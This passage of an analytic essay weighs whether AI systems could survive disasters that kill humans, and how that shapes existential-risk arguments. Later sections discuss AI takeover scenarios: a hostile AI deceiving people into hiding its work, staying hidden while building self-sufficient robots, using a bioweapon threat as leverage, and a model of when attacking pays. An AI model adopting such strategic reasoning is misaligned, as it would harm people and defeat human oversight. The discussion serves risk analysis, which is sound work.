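| | EMP Commission | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Peak strength of the slow pulse | 85 volts per kilometre | 35 volts per kilometre |
| Voltage at which protective relays malfunctioned in tests | 3,000–5,000 | 15,000–80,000 |
| Expected result | A nationwide blackout that could last a year or longer | Possible regional blackouts, with widespread transformer damage unlikely |

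The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) bases its higher figure for the slow pulse on measurements from two Soviet tests, while EPRI used a model from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. EPRI rejected the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Horton expects recovery to be like that from earlier blackouts if utilities protect their equipment against the fast pulse.

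In *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019), a group of military, academic and industry specialists objected that EPRI had assumed a single weapon exploding at 200 kilometres, when a burst at 75 kilometres would produce a much stronger fast pulse. They also thought EPRI had underestimated how faults spread. EPRI estimated that a pulse could damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of transmission line ends, or 15% if the pulse were stronger. That could mean thousands of faults at once. Yet EPRI expected a pulse over the grid that failed in 2003 to cut off only about 40% as much demand as that year's blackout, which began when trees touched a few power lines.

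This objection is fair, and EPRI also studied only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said that a real pulse "would hit everything". EPRI's forecast is therefore probably closer to a lower limit on the damage. The commission's forecast is closer to an upper limit, since a year-long blackout would require either a great many broken transformers or a failure to organise repairs.

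Neither side tested a whole data centre. EPRI found that a substation building with metal on all six sides protected the relays inside well enough, so a metal-clad data centre with fibre-optic links might protect its chips too. Spare chips in a metal container would probably be safe. But the commission warns that backup generators, uninterruptible power supplies and parts of solar systems are vulnerable, so a data centre could be left with working chips but no power. The AI powered by rooftop solar panels in the earlier thought experiment would need the panels' electronics to survive too.

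Governments might also want to stop machines deliberately, and RAND published a paper in November 2025 on possible responses to a rogue AI. A single pulse could not reach machines all over the world, because it affects only places in direct line of sight of the explosion. For a burst at height h above an Earth of radius R, the share of the surface within view is:

h ÷ 2(R + h)

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst at an altitude of 400 kilometres reaches about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the planet would take at least 34 bursts, and more in practice because the areas they reach would have to overlap. Such an attack would also cut off power to the people it was meant to protect.

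### How much radiation they can take

Radiation gives machines a clearer advantage. The gray measures how much radiation energy a body or object absorbs per kilogram. Rough tolerances for a dose received over a short time are:

| | Dose that kills or disables |
|---|---|
| A person | About 4–5 grays kills half of those exposed, without treatment |
| Ordinary electronics | Often 50–500 grays, though some parts fail sooner |
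| Electronics hardened for space | Roughly 1,000–10,000 grays |

Suppose fallout from a nuclear explosion gave off 10 grays an hour outdoors, one hour after the blast. Fallout decays quickly, with the rate falling roughly as time to the power −1.2. The total dose outdoors from then on would be:

10 × ∫₁^∞ t^(−1.2) dt = 50 grays

A dose of 50 grays is about ten times what would kill a person, but it is enough to damage only the weaker electronics. A building that blocked nine-tenths of the radiation would reduce the dose inside to 5 grays. Servers there would probably keep running, but a technician who stayed with them might well die.

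Electronics do have weaknesses that people lack. A single energetic particle can change a stored number and crash a program, even when the total dose is harmless. A robot's cameras can also fail before its other parts do, which leaves its operators unable to see through them.

At Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities tried to use robots to clear radioactive debris from the roof beside the destroyed reactor. Some did useful work, but others, including one from West Germany, failed in the radiation or got stuck in the rubble. More than 3,000 men then did much of the job with shovels, in turns lasting from under a minute to a few minutes. At 20 grays an hour, a person would reach the clean-up workers' limit of about 0.25 grays in 45 seconds, and a robot working for 24 hours would absorb 480 grays.

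The men were far more sensitive to radiation than the robots, but they succeeded because thousands of them shared the dose, and because they could climb over rubble and decide for themselves what to pick up.

Robots have improved since then, but several have still failed at Fukushima's melted reactors. In 2011, one became stranded after its communication cable snagged. In 2015, another got stuck inside a reactor's containment vessel after a few hours. In February 2017, operators withdrew a cleaning robot after about two hours because radiation was making its camera fail, and the robot they sent in a week later got stuck. That July, however, a small swimming robot went where a person would have died and filmed what was probably melted fuel.

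The argument that machines would outlast people assumes they can work beside a melted reactor, and they can, though not reliably. It would be even harder for them to repair equipment there without human help. At most data centres, fallout would threaten the staff more than the chips.

### Drones in the Gulf

War has already damaged data centres. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* describes the UAE attack as the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to put out fires caused more damage.

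Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that others can take over if one fails. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). That distance is enough to protect against a fire or a local flood, but in a war one enemy can attack every zone. War is therefore the kind of shared risk that Sandberg and Armstrong expected to dominate. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline.

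In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the backup design could withstand. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that more than six months after the first strikes, over 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and only five had been restored in each.

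Information with copies elsewhere fared much better. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon told customers that most of them had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. An AI model with copies on several continents would also fare better. The attacks show that a few drones can disable running machines for months, but that destroying every stored copy would be much harder.

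### Two million chips in one place

The Wall Street Journal notes that AI data centres tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. It reports that they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. The UAE has planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres, less than half the area of Manhattan. The campus could run two million of today's accelerators at 2.5 kilowatts each, and at the Journal's rate it would cost at least $250 billion.

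After the strikes, the UAE began considering a network of smaller sites across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The change would not affect the campus's first gigawatt, which is already under construction. Other possible defences include nets, jammers, missile interceptors and underground buildings. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and geopolitics at the Carnegie Endowment, told EnterpriseAM that such protection is possible but expensive. Companies also have reasons to keep chips close together, since training a large model across distant sites is slower and more complicated.

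Chip factories are concentrated too. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips at a few sites in western Taiwan, within range of missiles on the Chinese mainland. After a major earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, but its engineers were there and its most important machines were undamaged. If missiles destroyed those machines, replacing them would depend on the narrow supply chain described earlier.

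People are spread much more widely than AI hardware. The world's 20 largest cities hold only about 5 or 6% of humanity, whereas 20 campuses of the size planned in the UAE could hold 40 million accelerators. An attacker who destroyed a few dozen sites might therefore eliminate most of the world's capacity to run large AI models and leave more than 90% of people alive.

That might not stop every AI system. Billions of phones and laptops are spread almost as widely as people, and many can run small models. A single modern AI processor in a university basement could run a large model. But the surviving systems would be weaker and far fewer.

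### Water, food and medicine

A long blackout would endanger people even if its cause did not physically harm them. Most towns need electricity to pump and treat water. Fuel stations need it for their pumps, and shops need deliveries and refrigeration. Dialysis patients could die within days or weeks, and insulin would spoil faster without refrigeration. Gulf cities would run short of drinking water especially quickly because they get most of it from desalination plants.

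The EMP Commission warns that an extended blackout could kill a large fraction of Americans through disease, starvation and the collapse of society. It points out that the United States had fewer than 60 million people for most of the 1800s, when Americans had the skills and equipment to live without electricity. Today it has about 340 million, so if it could feed only 60 million, more than four-fifths would be at risk. The comparison is crude because modern Americans have better seeds and medical knowledge, but few have draught animals or know how to farm with them.

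Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and some homes had no power for nearly a year. Researchers estimated about 2,975 extra deaths over roughly the first five months, or about 0.1% of the population, including some caused by the storm itself. But ships and planes brought food, fuel and repair crews from places with power. A blackout across a whole continent would leave far fewer people able to provide such help.

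Solar storms usually do most harm to grids at high latitudes, and one nuclear burst covers only a few per cent of the planet. So many countries would probably keep enough electricity to send food and equipment to the blacked-out region, unless the burst was part of a larger nuclear war. These disasters could kill millions of people there, but they would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

### Who could start again

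If electricity did not return for decades, some people could live without industry and learn faster than their ancestors did. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the science writer Lewis Dartnell argues that survivors could skip centuries of trial and error if somebody told them the most useful inventions to try. Many people might still die before the survivors had learned enough.

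AI systems have no such fallback, and today's would mostly stay off until people had repaired the grid and decided that running AI was a good use of the first available electricity.

A self-sufficient machine population could do its own repairs, but electrical disasters would threaten all of it, as a pandemic threatens all of humanity. Protection would be fairly simple. Satellites and telescopes usually give at least half a day's warning of a severe solar storm, so the machines could disconnect long power lines and shut down vulnerable equipment. A nuclear attack might come without warning, so they would also need shielded spares. One site might be enough to begin restoring the rest if it had its own power, working robots, a stock of transformers and the tools to make more parts before the stock ran out.

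## How survival assumptions shape accounts of existential risk

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. If a plague killed every human but left self-sufficient machines running, philosophers would disagree about whether it counted as one. Assumptions about who survives also affect how likely people think AI is to kill everyone, whether they expect survivors to rebuild, and whether they think the threat of mutual destruction could restrain a hostile AI.

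### Whose extinction counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he used it for any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

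The definition doesn't mention our species. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom explains that the boundaries of a biological species may not match what we have reason to value. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, the result might be very good. In his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), he adds that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be if their quality of life were far worse than ours.

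His estimates of how much life the future could hold make the choice of definition more important. He gives lower bounds of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans spread across the reachable universe and 10⁵⁴ for minds running on computers. On those figures, nearly all potential life is in machines, so a definition limited to our species would exclude it.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we give rise to. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Intelligent machines that survived would therefore count as part of humanity only if they could also act for moral reasons.

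Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that adds sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain, and so covers the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She thinks the replacement of humans by intelligent, sentient successors need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even replacement by machines without sentience might not be one if the machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

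Applied to some possible survivors, the definitions give these results:

| What is left | Are humans extinct? | Bostrom's definition | Greaves's extinction-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight million people, who rebuild | No | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Eight million people, who never rebuild | No | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Stored copies that nobody ever runs | Yes | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
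| Sentient machines with good lives, which keep advancing | Yes | Not necessarily a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Sentient machines that maintain themselves but never advance | Yes | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Advanced machines without sentience | Yes | Probably a catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Bostrom counts the second and fifth rows as "permanent stagnation", because intelligent life survives but never approaches the most advanced technology possible. He would call the last row a "flawed realization", since the future might be rich but have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Greaves does not think an extinction-based definition is enough, partly because it leaves out the second row.

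Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of this way of thinking, objects in Salon (2023) that by human extinction most people simply mean that our species disappears forever, which Torres calls *terminal* extinction. *Final* extinction also requires that we leave no successors. If machines survived us and counted as successors, our extinction would be terminal but not final.

Nobody would know at first which row of the table the machines belonged in. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, suggest a definition that can handle this uncertainty. For them, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. Suppose everyone has died, and there is a 20% chance that the surviving machines will build a future half as good as ours would have been. Otherwise they will build nothing of value. The share of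 expected value that remains is:

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

The deaths would be an existential catastrophe because they would eliminate 90% of the expected value. If the machines then turned out to be building the good future, expected value would rise from 10% to 50% of its original level. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe".

### Catastrophe or succession

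Some people in AI would welcome machine successors, or at least not mind them much. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He said that humans succeeded many earlier forms of life, and that it is arrogant to think ours should last forever. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, says he meets many people working in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humanity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. It is unclear how common this view is.

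A more careful argument for succession is that, if what matters about us is that we can think, feel and live well, machines that did these things better would have at least as much claim to the future. Greaves also notes that some people think our early extinction would be good on balance because of the harm we do to other species. But that argument is weaker if machines replace us, since Landry and Ellen expect self-sustaining machines to kill the other species too.

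Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply to the succession view in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They even think humanity should build superintelligent AI someday. Their objections are about what would happen if people built it soon:

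- Killing everyone alive would be a terrible tragedy in itself, whatever came afterwards.
- A superintelligent AI might not be conscious.
- Even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.
- It could prevent any other civilisation from developing within its reach, including ones that value variety.

Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone and turns galaxy after galaxy into puppet shows. The shows are very complex and no two are alike, but nobody is watching. He is answering people who think an AI's future would be valuable as long as its goals were complicated.

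Much of this disagreement is about facts. Sutton and his critics might agree that a universe of happy, curious machines would be wonderful but disagree about how likely it is. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their more optimistic opponents can test their predictions about what a superintelligent AI would want. Separately, someone could think the machines' future would be excellent and still object to killing everyone now alive, just as a murder is wrong even if the heir uses the money well.

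Yudkowsky and Soares also say there is no need to choose between a future for humans only and handing power to the first superintelligence people build. They say people could wait until they knew how to create minds that would live alongside them. This is a strong argument against hurrying, but it doesn't apply to a plague that no AI started. People would die in that plague whatever the machines were like, and the question would be whether it was better for the machines to survive or to stop.

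It would be better for the machines to survive if they had good lives, but if they had no experiences at all, their survival could be worse than their extinction, because they might prevent another intelligent species from evolving. Bostrom thinks it conceivable, though far from certain, that such a species would evolve during the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable. A growing machine population would probably take the land and sunlight that the species needed. Machines that only maintained what they had might leave room for it.

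### RAND's attempt to find a way

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer's team at RAND examined only whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, not how likely one was to try. Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such numbers were much use to governments.

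Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team then looked for scenarios that would disprove the hypothesis. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

| Scenario | What the team concluded | Main obstacle for the AI |
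|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter |
| Disease | Could not rule out extinction | Isolated communities |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A real extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear | Hiding a huge industrial project from people |

Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles, so the heating scenario involves much more powerful greenhouse gases. Data centres could probably cope with the heat better than people could.

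According to the team, to cause human extinction in any scenario, an AI would have to aim for it, gain control of key physical systems, and persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human maintainers, because it would still have survivors to find after society collapsed.

Today's AI systems are weakest at carrying on without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's judgement that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop before it reached the isolated communities.

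This makes estimates of extinction risk very sensitive to forecasts of automation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI that meets the other three requirements will attack within ten years. On Cotra's forecast, it would more likely than not be self-sufficient by the end of that time, so the risk could be 5% or more. On Lee's forecast, the chance of self-sufficiency is below 10%, so the risk is below 1%. The real gap may be smaller, because RAND's requirement is easier to meet than Cotra's definition. The AI would only have to last until it had found the last survivors, and it would not need to grow.

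The other requirements are also far from met. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. But Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue systems people worry about.

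Vermeer doesn't think the findings justify stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research. Most of these measures would make extinction less likely even if AI were not involved.

### An AI that can wait

The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness group, thinks RAND should have studied how an AI could take control rather than how it could cause extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI might likewise take control after killing very few people, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

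The example leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the invasion, but adding them would not change the argument much. More importantly, the occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign army.

One critic replied that the Observatory had changed the subject, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of killing everyone, and being in control does not make nuclear weapons more effective for that purpose. A defender answered that control does make killing easier, because a ruler can order some people to attack others, as many genocides have shown. The defender added that an AI that stayed in control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years.

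The defender's answer seems right about a permanent ruler, but permanence is a strong assumption. Suppose that in each year there is a 1% chance that the AI in control causes human extinction. If its control never ended, the chance of extinction within 300 years would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Now suppose there is also a 4% chance each year that people regain control for good. Extinction would then come first only one time in five, however long anyone waited:

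1% ÷ (1% + 4%) = 20%

An AI that needed human workers would have to keep many of them alive and willing to work while it waited. But it could use that time to have them build the robots and factories it lacked, and so meet RAND's requirements one by one. Its dependence on people would then delay extinction without preventing it. The delay could also give people more chances to notice what was happening and stop cooperating.

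The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three ways of killing people, when an AI much cleverer than the researchers might find others. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. But it doesn't show how likely those other ways are, and one reader complained that the Observatory gave no concrete example. The Observatory accepts that its scenarios are speculative.

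### Rebuilding with an enemy still active

A natural disaster doesn't react to what the survivors do. Most soot falls out of the air within about ten years, and an epidemic ends when too few people can still be infected. Bostrom expects people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse, perhaps one caused by nuclear war. He says anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail.

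A hostile AI that was still running could explain why survivors never recovered, since it could attack any group that built a power station or a radio. Bostrom also discusses a future in which civilisation collapses every time people rebuild it. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring about each collapse but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to recur whatever people had learned. It is hard to think of a natural disaster that fits, but a machine population whose only aim was to prevent competition might.

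RAND's team points out that a collapse leaves survivors more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people remained to repopulate the Earth. An adversary could cause that next catastrophe, and could also remove the protection of having many separate groups. Rodriguez calculated a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing all 800 groups by assuming that their fates were independent, which they would not be if the same AI was looking for all of them.

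The AI could keep looking only as long as its machines worked. Suppose it destroys 10% of the remaining groups each year, and no group splits or learns to hide better. If the AI can maintain its machines, fewer than one of the 800 groups would remain, on average, after 64 years.

Suppose instead that it can't replace its hardware, that 9% fails every year, and that its rate of attack falls in proportion. The share of groups that it never destroys is:

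(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.91) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.91²) × … ≈ 32%

About 255 groups would outlast it. These rates are invented, but they show that a lasting threat to recovery requires machines that can repair themselves. Machines that keep running but cannot repair themselves would be dangerous for a decade or two, which could still be enough if the survivors were few and hungry. The machines would not need to grow, because holding people back requires much less equipment than building a new economy.

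A stored copy could do nothing to stop people from rebuilding, but their descendants might find the files centuries later, build computers that could run them and restart the AI. This danger would return only when civilisation could make fast chips again, and the descendants could avoid it by destroying the files or leaving them alone.

An AI that still needed human workers might want civilisation to recover because it would otherwise run out of parts. It might share electricity and medicine with survivors while keeping control of what they built. This could prevent extinction but would still be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if the AI permanently kept people or anyone else from realising much of the future's potential.

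### Whom mutual destruction deters

Nuclear deterrence works, as far as it does, because each side expects to suffer terribly if it attacks. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that the threat of retaliation might restrain a hostile AI much less than it restrains a government.

Humans and AI systems are vulnerable to different weapons. A biological weapon could kill most people without damaging the machines that AI systems run on. If an AI had shown that it could release one, governments might hesitate to destroy its data centres even after discovering that it was hostile. Patel suggested that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and the AI's promises of good treatment, which might be true.

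AIs may also care about different losses. Shulman thinks the goals they develop in training may not include keeping any particular copy alive, because developers constantly create and delete copies during that process. A group of AIs might accept the destruction of nearly all its members if a few copies survived with the equipment to rebuild. Patel compared these AIs to worker ants that die to save the queen.

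Today's AI systems lack that equipment. Shulman calls it a "seed", a set of tools that can make more parts than it loses to decay and eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation. He considers this a very extreme technological demand. With current technology, a seed would have to be very large because things like chip factories depend on long supply chains, so the AI would probably have to invent something more compact first. Without a seed, the AI would also stop if a disease killed its workers.

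A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful attack and lose L if the collapse that followed destroyed it, and let d be the chance of that destruction. Attacking is worse than doing nothing when:

d × L > (1 − d) × G, or equivalently d > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the AI will hold back whenever destruction is more likely than not. An AI that killed all its workers today would almost certainly be destroyed, so even a very large gain would not make the attack worthwhile. But if the AI expects people to switch it off soon, it has less to lose. If the loss L is only a ninth of the gain G, it will attack unless the probability of destruction d is above 90%. An AI that cannot plan ahead, or doesn't care about surviving, would not make this comparison.

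Dependence on human workers also makes an AI's threats less believable. A government could reason that an AI that still needed power-station staff would destroy itself by carrying out its threat, and could therefore refuse its demands. Refusing would be very dangerous if the government was wrong about the AI's goals or how many robots it had.

The balance would also shift over time. In Shulman's scenario, the AI demands that people leave it alone while it builds robots and factories that can operate without human help. Each year of this truce would make the AI less vulnerable, while people would remain just as vulnerable to disease unless they built better defences. A government that expected this would have a reason to act early, and an AI that expected early action would have a reason to stay hidden.

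Shulman thinks hidden AIs would benefit from the global supply chain, since people would be building everything the AIs needed. He thinks large data centres offer some protection because they are easy to identify and attack, but mainly in the early period. He sees the industry's centralisation as useful mostly because governments could regulate it before any of this began.

AIs might also restrain each other. If several rival groups of AIs were competing for power, two that fought could both lose to a third that stayed out. Shulman compares this to a lion that attacks a rival, risking death to remove only one of its many competitors. This deterrence would not depend on the AIs needing people, but it would protect people only if attacking them was likely to start a fight among the AIs.

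### Why we see no other civilisations

If AI usually destroyed the civilisations that built it, this might seem to explain why astronomers have found no sign of others. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, most of them probably with planets. Travellers moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. In 1998, Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread across space. The filter might be in our past, for example if life hardly ever starts, or still ahead of us.

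AI does not fit well as a Great Filter that is still ahead of us. If AI systems outlived the civilisations that built them and spread, the galaxy should be full of machines, and astronomers would be at least as likely to notice a civilisation of robots as any other. A nuclear war or a plague would better explain why we see no other civilisations, provided it killed everyone and left no machines to continue the civilisation.

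The argument requires the highest level of machine survival, a population that can grow. Suppose 1,000 civilisations in the galaxy had built advanced AI, and that each had just a 1% chance of leaving machines that spread visibly. The chance that none of them did would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000. For silence to be as likely as not, the chance for each civilisation would have to be below about 0.07%. AI could therefore explain the silence only if it nearly always stopped along with its makers.

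If machines fail without people, this could happen when an AI kills its makers before it can run an economy, and the power stations then shut down. But it would have to happen almost every time, and AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term plans would have good reason to wait. It seems unlikely that nearly all AIs would act too early.

Machines might also survive without spreading. Most of Yamakawa's digital society would be dormant, which would make it hard to see from far away. Bostrom mentions that a civilisation might do some of its computing more efficiently by saving its energy until the universe was older and colder. But it would still have a reason to collect resources early, before a rival took them or the stars burned them up, and only one population would need to expand to produce signs that others could detect.

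The galaxy's apparent emptiness does not show that AI is safe. It would look just as empty if we were the first civilisation to get this far, and AI could still kill us. Our observations are also biased, because if expanding machines took over every planet they reached, nobody could observe the sky from a planet already taken. But unless the machines travelled at close to the speed of light, we should still be able to see some of them before they arrived.
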